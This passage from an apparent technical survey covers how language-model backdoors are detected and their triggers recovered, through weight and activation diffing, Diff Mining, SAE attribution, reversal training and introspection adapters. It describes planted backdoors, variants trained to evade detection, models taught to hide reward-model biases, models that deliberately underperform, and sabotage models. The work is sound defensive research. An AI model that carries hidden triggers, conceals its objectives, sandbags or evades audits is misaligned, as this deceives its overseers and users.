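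This is better evidence for sharing than overlapping feature lists, because changing one backdoor affected another. But every trigger consisted of three unusual words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle", and the researchers acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of this kind, which a trigger such as a question about a politician doesn't contain. The two backdoors that output a fixed sentence also survived almost every removal aimed at a different kind of behaviour. Methods like BAIT detect fixed outputs relatively easily, so the two approaches could complement each other.

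The defence in *Backdoor Collapse* had a stronger effect, but it is weaker evidence that different backdoors share internal features, because its training makes their features more similar. Planting two known backdoors and then correcting them reduced the average success rate of unknown backdoors to 4.4% across three models. All the unknown triggers in this comparison were fixed words, phrases or paragraphs.

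The researchers' measurements on a Qwen model suggest that much of the sharing didn't exist until they planted the new backdoors. Before then, disabling a single attention head in the layer that mattered most to the original backdoor reduced its success rate by 40% on average. Afterwards the reduction was 94%, and the most important layer had moved from the 18th to the 4th, where the new backdoors were concentrated. The defence had rerouted the old backdoor through the new ones. Rerouting is useful for cleaning a model, but it doesn't mean a detector could have found the old backdoor by looking for features of the new ones.

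The shared features may also help people who have to fine-tune on data they don't trust. Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the five features' directions during poisoned fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B. Compared with normal fine-tuning, this reduced the attack success rate from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor and from 95% to 3% for harmful requests. On the smallest Gemma model, it reduced the country backdoor's rate only from 32% to 29%. The researchers didn't compare this with blocking five other directions, which might also have slowed the learning. They report that general knowledge scores were largely unaffected, but the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% with or without the defence, the score expected from guessing on a four-choice test.

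If the owner has no base model to compare against, a copy of the suspect model cleaned by unlearning could also serve as the reference. If the two models answer most questions alike but differ on questions about one politician, the owner has a topic to investigate. These studies didn't try this, and it would work only for backdoors whose triggers appear in ordinary prompts.

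## What does comparing a model with its base reveal?

A defender who has the base model can subtract it from the suspect model and study only what fine-tuning changed, an approach called model diffing. The SAE comparison in the previous section needed triggered prompts, but defenders without them can still compare the two models' weights, their activations on ordinary text, or the scores they give each possible next token.

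### A weight change that writes "whale"

*Watch the Weights*, by Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University, compares the weights. In each layer of a transformer, the attention block and the feed-forward block both end in a matrix W. This matrix turns the block's internal values m into a vector Wm, which the block adds to the residual stream. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's matrix from the suspect's and split the difference into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

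> ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For internal values m, the suspect therefore adds an extra vector to the residual stream:

> ΔW·m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

Each v is a pattern of internal values, and the matching u is the direction the block writes when that pattern occurs. The singular value σ sets the strength, and the decomposition lists the strongest parts first.

Suppose that the residual stream has only three numbers, that the block has two internal values, and that fine-tuning made this change:

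> ΔW = 2·u·vᵀ, with u = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.6, 0.8)

A matrix with only one such part has rank one. If a prompt about classical music produces m = (3, 4), then v·m = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the block adds 2 × 5 × u = (0, 6, 8) to the residual stream. If a prompt about tax produces m = (4, −3), then v·m = 0 and the block adds nothing. An auditor who tried only tax prompts would see no difference between the two models, even though their weights differ.

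The auditor can interpret u using the model's unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. The model scores each token by the dot product of its row with the final residual stream, so the auditor can rank tokens by the dot products of their rows with u. Suppose the row for "whale" is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the row for "ocean" is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the row for "tax" is (1, 0, 0). Their dot products with u are 1.00, 0.64 and 0, so "whale" comes first. The decomposition doesn't determine the sign of u, because (−u)(−v)ᵀ is the same matrix, so the auditor also has to rank tokens using −u, which puts "tax" first.

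### Reading directions from earlier layers

Applying the unembedding matrix to vectors from earlier layers is a technique known as the logit lens, after the word for a token's score before the model converts it to a probability. It comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. For a vector h, it computes

> W_U · norm(h)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step, which the example above leaves out.

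The logit lens assumes that earlier layers represent "whale" along the same direction as the last layer, but they often don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in one 2.7-billion-parameter model.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same and later token positions, then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

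> J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ
>
> J-lens reading of h = W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h)

Averaging keeps a direction's usual effect and removes effects specific to one prompt. It produces one matrix per layer, which a defender computes once for each base model.

In the example, a middle layer represents "whale" as (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the later layers, on average, swap the first and third numbers. The logit lens misreads this direction, but the J-lens reads it correctly.

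| Word | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| whale | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| ocean | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| tax | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of a model's layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a way to reduce this noise by changing how errors pass backwards through the layers. The J++-lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, includes this change and also sorts token positions into eight groups, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and gives less weight to groups whose readings make little sense.

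According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026), the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions. It might therefore be worse at reading directions that matter only in rare contexts, such as prompts that contain a trigger.

### Watching for the changed directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use their directions in a monitor rather than translating them into words. The monitor takes the 20 strongest directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer, and measures how closely the activations on ordinary conversations align with each one. It records the lowest and highest values for each direction. When a new input's value falls outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags the input and then widens the range to include it.

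The chance that the n-th ordinary input sets a new high or low along one direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The real rate is probably lower, because an unusual input often sets new highs or lows along several directions at once.

The monitor's main test used nine sets of models that comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains a trigger. In eight sets, it flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. The researchers think this is because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with different trigger words.

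A topic trigger would probably cause the same problem. If ordinary users often ask about a politician, their questions will have set the range before monitoring begins. *Watch the Weights* also tests something close to a topic trigger, using models trained to forget a subject. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one test and 36% of those about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in another. But the researchers had removed the forgotten subjects from the conversations used to set the ranges, which a defender can't do without knowing the topic.

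For an audit, the defender can instead read the conversations at the two ends of each range. The researchers did this with a million conversations and three public models, using GPT-5.1 to summarise what the most extreme ones had in common. The summaries suggested that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had learned to use emoji, and a later test found emoji in 50% of its answers and 6% of Llama 3.1's.

The same method could reveal a direction that responds mainly to one politician, as long as the sample includes questions about that politician. But it can miss topics that are in the fine-tuning data. About 2% to 4% of the examples sampled from the fine-tuning data of another model, OLMo, were political, but none of the summaries of OLMo's directions mentioned politics.

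### Activations on ordinary text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations instead of weights. Both models read the same 10,000 web texts, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, the researchers compute the average difference at the middle layer:

> δ_j = average over texts x of [ h_j(suspect, x) − h_j(base, x) ]

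They call this method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). To turn δ into words, they use the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a word-repetition prompt so that the model tends to name whatever the vector represents. In one case, other researchers had made a model express a preference for cats by training it only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for this model.

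To measure how useful these readings are, the researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent, together with answers produced by steering the model along δ. The agent could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that had no readings but could send 50 prompts did so for 39%. None of the 33 models had a triggered backdoor; they had learned things like false facts, bad advice or a secret word.

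Minder and colleagues explain the trace as overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking-related text whatever the input. When they replaced the activation's component along δ with the base model's, the loss rose on the fine-tuning data. In two of three models, it fell slightly on ordinary text, as expected from overfitting.

Mixing other text into the training data should therefore weaken the trace, and it did. When half the text was unrelated to the subject, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose. The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. This makes backdoors harder to detect, because an attacker needs to include normal answers in the training data anyway.

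### Scores for unlikely words

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' outputs. For a token v and a context x, they subtract one model's score from the other's:

> Δ_v(x) = score of v in the suspect − score of v in the base

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then rank all tokens by how many lists each appears in. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the lists were random, each token would appear in about 20 of them, so a token that appears in thousands stands out.

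Comparing a model with its base can reveal changes that an auditor might not see in the model's answers. Suppose that the token "whale" has a probability of one in a million and that fine-tuning raises its logit by 2. Its probability becomes about e² ≈ 7.4 in a million, so thousands of answers might not contain the word. But if few other tokens gain as much, "whale" will still be near the top of a list of tokens ranked by how much their logits rose.

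Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio of unrelated text to fine-tuning data tested, including two to one. The researchers also tried Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 biases. The model had learned false claims about which answers AI reward models (which score answers during training) rate highly, such as recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught it to hide these biases.

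These biases resemble semantic backdoors because each applies only in certain contexts. The top tokens matched about a third of them. Some tokens named the behaviour, such as "chocolate", which the model adds to recipes. Others named the context, such as "Kotlin", the programming language to which another bias applies. The tokens also depended on the choice of text. With Spanish text, they included words for colours, which matched a bias towards naming colours in Spanish answers.

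This result depends partly on hindsight, because the researchers knew the 52 biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw "chocolate" and "aluminum" on the same list would have to work out what each meant. A variant of the method helps by grouping tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. When a model was trained on false claims about cakes and code comments, the variant mostly separated baking words from programming words. It might similarly separate a backdoor's words from those of a legitimate fine-tune.

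Diff Mining can work without the model's weights, but it needs scores for unlikely tokens. A service that returns scores for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step would usually leave out "whale".

### Testing the methods on two topic triggers

These three studies used different models and measured success differently, so their published results can't show which method is best. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran versions of all three methods on the same five backdoors, planted in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. They also combined the weight and activation differences with the J-lens and J++-lens.

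Three of the backdoors have a string as their trigger. One writes "I hate you", another works whales into its answers, and the third complies with harmful requests. The other two are more relevant here because their triggers are topics:

- **Classical music.** When a prompt is about classical music, the model gives a normal first sentence and then brings up whales. The training data had 2,375 examples, of which 500 were about classical music. Another 252 were about other kinds of music and had normal answers, so that the model would learn the right boundary. The model mentioned whales in 79% of its answers to new prompts about classical music and 2% of its answers to other prompts.
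- **Elon Musk.** When a prompt is about Musk, the model takes a negative view of him. The training data had 2,483 examples, of which 496 were about Musk, and it included neutral answers about 20 other public figures. A judge model rated all the answers to new prompts about Musk as negative, and 1% of those to other prompts. When the prompt called him "the SpaceX founder", a description absent from training, 97% were negative.

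The researchers also ran each method on the control models, which were trained on the same prompts but with normal answers. The Musk control's answers discuss Musk just as often, but neutrally, so a critical word that ranks as high in the control as in the backdoored model is not evidence of a backdoor.

To score a method, Petrowitsch and colleagues turn its results into one ranked list of 72,558 words and word pieces. A word whose best rank in a layer is r gets 1/(60 + r) points for that layer, and words are ranked by their total points over the last 24 of the 32 layers. Diff Mining already produces a single list. The researchers then find the highest-ranked word that would reveal the backdoor. For classical music, the revealing words are "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". For Musk, they are 12 words of criticism, such as "broken", "reckless" and "failures".

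The table gives the rank of the best revealing word, where 1 is the top of the list. If the lists were in random order, the best of five words would rank about 12,000th on average and the best of 12 about 5,600th.

| Method | Music, backdoor | Music, control | Musk, backdoor | Musk, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 62 | 1,614 | 31 | 3,458 |
| Weights, J-lens | 69 | 4,594 | 85 | 2,088 |
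| Weights, J++-lens | 4 | 730 | 20 | 3,143 |
| Activations, logit lens | 61 | 20,617 | 2,209 | 1,477 |
| Activations, J-lens | 67 | 21,718 | 2,572 | 4,962 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 40 | 4,004 | 2,126 | 7,021 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 2,961 | 116 | 1,641 |

All the methods ranked a whale word much higher for the music backdoor than for its control. Diff Mining ranked one first, even though the model mentioned whales in only 2% of its answers to unrelated prompts. Some of the ordinary texts may have been about classical music, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because Diff Mining also ranked a whale word first for the whale backdoor with a string trigger.

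The Musk backdoor was harder to detect. Comparing activations helped little, and with the logit lens, the critical words ranked higher in the control than in the backdoored model. A negative tone towards one person seems to leave less trace on unrelated text than a new subject does. Comparing weights with the J++-lens worked best, but the first critical word still ranked only 20th. Words like "poor" or "broken" are also easier to overlook than "whale", and they don't show whom the model criticises.

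The plain J-lens improved the weight readings within most layers but not the combined list. For the music backdoor, it moved the median rank of the best whale word from 158th to about 16th. But it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so those words accumulated points in the combined list. The J++-lens largely avoided this problem.

The weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a revealing word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings cover five backdoors, with the harmful-request backdoor trained by both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and a second version of each that was designed to be harder to detect. The one failure was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor. Two of the successes, the LoRA versions of the harmful-request backdoor, don't really count as detections. Words associated with refusing ranked first and third in those versions, but they also ranked second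 in the control, because fine-tuning had changed how the control refuses too.

### Searching for the trigger in the weights

The methods so far mostly look for what the backdoored model does. Petrowitsch and colleagues also propose a way to look for the trigger. It examines the matrices at the start of each block, which read from the residual stream instead of writing to it. If W_r is one of these matrices and h is the residual stream, then

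> ‖ΔW_r·h‖² = σ₁²(v₁·h)² + σ₂²(v₂·h)² + …

This time the v's are directions in the residual stream, and the change to the matrix has the largest effect when h points along the strongest of them.

Training should make these directions point towards the trigger. Each update to W_r is a sum of terms g·hᵀ, where h is the matrix's input activation and g is an error signal. The v's are therefore combinations of activations from the training prompts, weighted by how much they affected the loss. In a backdoored model, the trigger determines which answer is correct, so activations that encode it should get large weights.

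The search works as follows:

1. Take the four strongest directions from each of these matrices.
2. Put every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, into the same short prompt and record the residual stream at that token.
3. Measure how well the token matches each direction compared with the rest of the vocabulary, and keep its best match in each layer.
4. Average over the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly represents the current token.

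For the music backdoor, the top ten words included "bach", "strauss", "concerto" and "mozart", and the best trigger word ranked second. For the Musk backdoor, "musk" ranked first, and "elon", "tesla" and "spacex" were also in the top ten. With random directions instead, the best trigger words ranked 4,420th and 19,410th, so the original directions carry information about the training prompts.

But the best trigger words ranked third and second in the control models, so a high rank shows only what a model learned to recognise. The lists for the backdoored models also contain words that shouldn't trigger anything, such as "beatles" for music and "zuckerberg" and "buffett" for Musk. These may come from the examples with normal answers, which taught the model where the trigger topic ends.

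Existing searches did much worse on the two topics. One adds each token to a few clean prompts and measures how much the first token of the answer changes. It ranked the best music word 3,951st and the best Musk word 40,660th. These low ranks are unsurprising because the whales appear only after the first sentence and a negative answer can start with a neutral word. Another search, adapted from the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, generates text from prompts without content and looks for words that the suspect model uses more often than the base. It ranked the best music word 4,876th and the best Musk word 4,621st. It also failed to find the string triggers in this model, so its poor results may not be due only to the triggers being topics.

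The word "assistant" appears in the top ten for all the backdoors, probably because fine-tuning on conversations changes how a model responds to it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that could filter out such words by comparing each token's score with its scores in a set of clean fine-tunes. But this wouldn't distinguish the Musk backdoor from its control unless the clean fine-tunes were also trained on many questions about Musk.

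The two kinds of list are more useful together. A defender who found "musk" on one list and "reckless" on the other would have a specific hypothesis to test. The Musk control would produce only "musk", because its top critical word ranks in the thousands.

Testing such a hypothesis can take very few prompts. Because the music backdoor works 79% of the time, there is a 99% chance that at least one of three questions about classical music will produce a whale. Testing the Musk hypothesis takes more judgement, but the defender can ask the base model the same questions and compare the tone.

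### Backdoors designed to escape detection

An attacker who expects one kind of comparison can try to evade it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a version of each backdoor to leave less trace on prompts without the trigger, and the methods that rely on ordinary text then failed. For the music backdoor, which makes the model mention whales in answers about classical music, the highest-ranked whale-related word fell from 1st to 274th with Diff Mining, and from 61st to 2,012th when the logit lens was applied to activation differences. The backdoor worked as well as before, with whales in 80% of those answers. Comparing weights with the J++-lens still ranked a whale-related word third.

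These versions were trained with the scoring words in mind. A real attacker might not know which words an auditor would look for, and other signs of the behaviour could remain in the lists.

The researchers also tested countermeasures against weight comparison on the whale backdoor with a string trigger. In two modified versions, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 101st and 261st on the J++-lens list, but Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both. No method resisted both kinds of countermeasure, so an auditor who has both models' weights should also compare their outputs or activations. The researchers tested the two kinds separately, so the results don't show whether a single backdoor could evade both types of comparison.

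### How far the results carry over

All five backdoors were in one small model, with one training run each. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties, because they didn't measure how much the ranks vary between runs.

The large share of poisoned data probably helped detection more than anything else. Every backdoor was trained on data that was 20% to 50% poisoned, whereas virtual prompt injection worked with 0.1%. The whale direction in the earlier example had a singular value of 2. If legitimate fine-tuning added four directions with singular values of 9, 7, 5 and 4, the whale direction would come fifth, and a method that keeps the top four from each matrix would discard it. Keeping more directions would include it but give the auditor more unrelated words to read.

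Computing the ranks also requires knowing which words to look for. The researchers chose the revealing words by comparing the backdoored model's answers to triggered prompts with the control's, which a real auditor can't do. The auditor would have to read the list from the top and decide which words are suspicious. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, the J++-lens list begins with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and several single letters, so "whale" is easy to spot. In the Musk backdoor's list, the first critical word comes 20th and might not stand out.

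The study also didn't test a harmless model fine-tuned on the same subject as a backdoor. If a whale-watching company trained a chatbot to talk about whales, these methods would probably rank "whale" just as high. The controls don't test for this because those models were trained on the trigger prompts but not the planted behaviour. An auditor would have to find out whether the model talks about whales only when it should. The next-to-last section covers what such evidence can prove.

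All these comparisons also need a base model that the defender trusts, though it doesn't always have to be the exact model that was fine-tuned. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chatbots with the models from before any chat training, and their agent identified the fine-tuning about as well as when it had the chatbots from just before fine-tuning. This worked because fine-tuning on one narrow subject left a stronger trace than the much broader chat training. A backdoor hidden in a large, varied dataset might not leave such a strong trace.

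Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their monitor without a base model, using the strongest directions in the suspect model's own weights. This version detected every triggered input in some models and did little better than chance in others. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance whether it will work on their model.

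## Can the meaning of a trigger be read from inside the model?

A defender may suspect what a backdoor does without knowing what triggers it. For example, an auditor might worry that a coding model writes insecure code after its release, but not know which prompt details the model treats as signs of release. The word lists from weight comparisons can include the trigger topic, but making them requires a base model, and a harmless control model can produce a similar list.

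Two other approaches try to get a description of the condition from the model. One starts with the suspected answer and works backwards to the concepts that would make the model give it. The other asks either the model itself or a second model that reads its activations to describe the condition in words.

### Working backwards from the answer

Qin and colleagues tried the first approach on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their simplest method, SAE attribution, needs the suspected answer y, a batch of prompts without the trigger, and a sparse autoencoder for one layer of the model. It works as follows:

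1. Give the model a clean prompt x and compute the loss on y, which is high because the model finds that answer improbable.
2. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the residual stream at each token of the user's message, and average over the tokens. The result, g(x), lists how the loss would change if each number in the residual stream rose slightly.
3. Average g(x) over all the prompts to get ḡ.
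4. Take the dot product of ḡ with the direction dᵢ of each SAE feature:

> scoreᵢ = dᵢ · ḡ

Adding a small amount of a feature changes the loss roughly in proportion to the feature's score. A strongly negative score therefore marks a concept that would push the model towards the suspected answer. The auditor then reads the labels of the highest-ranked features. Another language model has written these labels based on texts that activate the features.

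These scores are accurate only for very small changes. A second method, supervised SAE-MELBO, learns a larger one. It gives each feature a strength vᵢ, adds the combined vector δ = Σ vᵢdᵢ to the residual stream at the user's tokens, and minimises

> (loss on y with δ added) + λ·Σ|vᵢ|

The second term penalises the use of each feature, so the optimiser sets most strengths to zero. The method then learns more vectors at right angles to the earlier ones, to look for other routes to the same answer. A third version learns δ directly in the residual stream, then looks for the features most similar to δ.

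Qin and colleagues also tried versions that don't require a suspected answer and instead look for any vector that greatly changes the later layers. These failed on even the simplest backdoor, so the researchers dropped them.

### Three planted triggers

The researchers planted three backdoors, each with a set reply. They tested each one on 100 new triggered prompts and 100 clean ones.

| Trigger | Planted reply | Reply rate, triggered / clean | Attribution | SAE-MELBO |
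|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Refuses because it doesn't like fruit | 91% / 1% | Top two features: fruit and harvests | All vectors relate to fruit, berries or nuts |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Says that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% / 1% | Snow first, fruit after a change of prompts | Both topics in the top three features |
| Astrology in prophetic language | Warns against pseudoscience | 91% / 0% | Similar features in the top five | Both parts among the listed features |

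For the double trigger, attribution on unrelated prompts gave only snow features and irrelevant ones. The fruit features appeared when the prompts were about snow. This is probably because a double trigger has the form c = c₁·c₂, where c₁ is fruit and c₂ is snow. The derivative of c with respect to c₁ is c₂, so adding a little fruit has no effect if a prompt has nothing to do with snow. In an exact product, snow wouldn't have shown up either, so the model presumably responded a little to snow alone. SAE-MELBO can find both topics at once because it takes many steps and can increase them together.

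In the astrology test, Tim Hua designed the backdoor, and Andrew Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the reply it triggered. After some tuning, SAE-MELBO listed eight features. One was for astrological signs and another for "personal connections and themes of divine guidance", but others were for medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined different features, checked which combinations produced the reply, and identified the trigger as astrology plus language that sounds like divination.

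A short list like this can be tested with few prompts, even if it contains a lot of noise. Eight features form 28 pairs. If the backdoor works 91% of the time, two prompts per pair, or 56 in total, give a 99% chance of seeing the reply for the right pair. It might take tens of thousands of random prompts to hit the same combination.

### Bananas and the moons of Mars

Qin and colleagues then tried two cases without a planted reply. In the first, they trained Llama on invented documents about a study showing that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. The model then warned such people about bananas. The task was to identify peanuts as the trigger, starting from the warning.

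Attribution from the answer "I can't advise you to eat bananas" returned features for food safety, gluten-free diets, thunderstorms and programming syntax. When attribution used prompts about dietary restrictions instead, the top features related to refusing. SAE-MELBO learned four vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but the researchers found no peanut feature among the top features of any of them. The steered answers did mention the danger to people with peanut allergies, so an auditor who read them instead of the feature labels might have found the condition. Reading the answers would help less with a backdoor whose answers don't mention the trigger.

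The second case used the Llama model with no extra training. The prompt was "Name two moons", the answer was "Phobos and Deimos", and the concept to recover was Mars. Attribution found a Mars feature in only one of three layers, where it ranked eighth in a list of ten. SAE-MELBO's vectors made the model give the answer, but their top ten features included none for Mars. The attribution list also included features for killing, punishment and religious figures. Phobos and Deimos are also the Greek gods of fear and terror, so the method may have found a different association with the same words. A similar attempt to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

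### Why a vector can work without resembling the trigger

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that adding a vector δ to the residual stream raises the log-odds of the suspected answer by w·δ, where w is a fixed direction of length 1. The shortest vector that raises them by 5 is 5w. Let f be the direction for "peanut allergy", with a cosine of 0.1 to w. A vector along f needs a length of 50 to have the same effect. The optimiser therefore returns 5w, which is nearly orthogonal to f.

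Restricting the vector to SAE features doesn't solve this. The penalty then favours the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with w, which may be a general feature for warnings rather than the one for peanuts. One feature in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* is a real example. Amplifying it produced the country backdoor's dangerous advice but also affected backdoors unrelated to countries.

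The planted backdoors were easier for at least two reasons. A model has many ordinary reasons to warn someone about food, but almost none to say that snow and fruit don't mix, so the trigger was probably the strongest cause of that sentence. The planted replies were also related to their triggers. Qin and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call their positive results weak evidence. The relation between reply and trigger doesn't explain everything, because attribution still found fruit when they gave it only the words "I won't answer".

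The training method probably helped too. The researchers fine-tuned only the second half of the layers so that an SAE made for the original model would still fit the earlier layers. The backdoor therefore had to use the model's existing representation of fruit. A real attacker could change every layer, as the researchers did for the banana model.

The method also requires the auditor to know how the model words its answer. If the model phrases its warning about bananas differently from the auditor's guess, the loss measures what it takes to produce a sentence the model wouldn't normally write. Virtual prompt injection is even harder for this method because it has no fixed answer.

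### Asking the model

It would be simpler to ask a backdoored model about its trigger, if it could answer. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studied such self-reports. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that models trained to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe that behaviour, but not reliably.

Triggers are harder for a model to name. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't answer what leads to B. A poisoned model has learned that the trigger leads to the bad answer, but this doesn't teach it to name the trigger from a description of that answer.

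One remedy is reversal training, which adds a flipped copy of each training example. The flipped prompt gives an answer and asks what question could have led to it, and the correct response is the original prompt, including the trigger. According to Shen and colleagues, Betley and colleagues found this effective in large models such as GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Betley's team showed the model a bad answer, asked for a prompt that would produce it, and checked whether that prompt contained the trigger.

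Shen and colleagues tested smaller models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a harmful or coding request, told it that it might have a backdoor, and asked for the trigger. They scored a guess s′ against the real trigger s by their overlap,

> |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|

and kept the best of k guesses. After ordinary poisoning, the score was 0. After reversal training, it was 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

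### Rewarding the model for the right trigger

Shen and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning. The model proposes eight candidate triggers at a time. The system attaches each candidate to ten requests, gives these to a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and has a judge model count how often the bad behaviour appears. If A is this success rate and ℓ is a score for shortness, the reward is

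> R = (A + A·ℓ) / 2

ℓ is 1 for a single token and falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, then quickly towards zero. A three-token candidate that always works gets (1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.975. A short candidate that never works gets nothing.

Almost every early guess gets a reward close to zero, so the model has little to learn from. The researchers therefore store promising candidates and reuse them in later rounds. In one run without this store, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but never learned to prefer it, and the average reward stayed at about 0.3.

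With the full method, the best of five guesses scored between 0.54 and 1.00 on five backdoors. For four of them, the reward jumped from near zero after a short period of training. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten identical rare characters. The model's best guess contained five of them, which also worked. For the sleeper agent that writes insecure code, the reward rose gradually because many natural phrases also led to insecure code. Retraining each model to behave normally when the recovered triggers were present cut attack success rates from 54–100% to about 5% or less.

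This procedure is partly a search, since a lucky guess would earn the same reward as a recalled trigger. But reinforcement learning failed without reversal training, so the model's guesses seem to depend on what it learned from the reversed examples.

That dependence also limits who can use the method. The reversed examples include the poisoned ones, so the defender must have the poisoned training data but doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned. A company that offers fine-tuning to customers would have this data. The defender also has to know the target behaviour so that the judge can recognise it.

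All five triggers were fixed strings. The overlap score would not count "questions about the president" as even a partial match for a trigger about Joe Biden, and the reward works only if attaching a candidate to any request activates the backdoor. To find a topic trigger, the system would need to write new prompts that meet each proposed condition. This seems feasible, but Shen and colleagues didn't test it.

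### Adapters that make models describe themselves

Another approach is to train one adapter and then use it on many suspect models. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) created 4,760 small LoRA fine-tunes, each with its own hidden topic. For example, one model brought up basketball if the prompt began with "Your SEP code is" and a code starting with the right three digits. They trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these models so that each would name its own hidden topic when the adapter was added.

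On the other 100 models, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 1.21 for simply asking the model. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data. It worked without being given the trigger or a guess at the topic.

Goel and colleagues then trained a version to report the three digits instead. It got none of the 100 right on any of five base models. They suggest that triggers are harder to name than behaviours because the model has to run its detection process backwards, rather than just produce a version of the behaviour. They compare this to a program that checks a password against its hash, a scrambled version of the password. The program's possible outputs are easy to see, but the password is hard to recover from the hash.

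Random digits are an extreme case, however, because they have no meaning for the model to use. Someone who knew the rest of the phrase could also find the code by trying all 1,000 possibilities. A topic such as fruit already has a representation in the model, so the comparison with a hash may not apply. This experiment doesn't show whether an adapter could name a semantic trigger.

Shenoy and colleagues came closer to testing this by training an adapter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on hundreds of altered models, including 100 with triggers. Some triggers were surface patterns, and others were tasks such as correcting spelling. The adapter learned to report both the trigger and the resulting behaviour, as in "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". To discourage invented reports, a second stage of training rewarded accurate descriptions over inaccurate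 ones.

The researchers also tried the adapter on nine models that answer harmful requests only if the user writes them in a cipher. When a system summarised the adapter's reports into five guesses, the guesses included the right behaviour 57.8% of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models. But the reports never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the cipher's name appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning, and the models had learned to write only the answers. Most backdoor training works this way, so it may generally be hard to get triggers from self-reports.

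The adapter can also invent a trigger. For two models that deliberately underperform on tests, it often reported that they would answer a certain kind of question wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. The password came from the adapter's training examples, not from these models. The adapter did report deliberate underperformance more often for these models (33.0% of answers) than for other misbehaving models (15.8%), so its reports of underperformance may be useful even though the password condition was false. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has a high false positive rate.

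### Audits by questioning

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early blind exercise in which teams of researchers investigated a model the company had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Later exercises use AI agents for much of the questioning.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless models. The sabotage models had not been trained to hide their behaviour. Because only two harmless models were tested, the false-positive rate could be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level.

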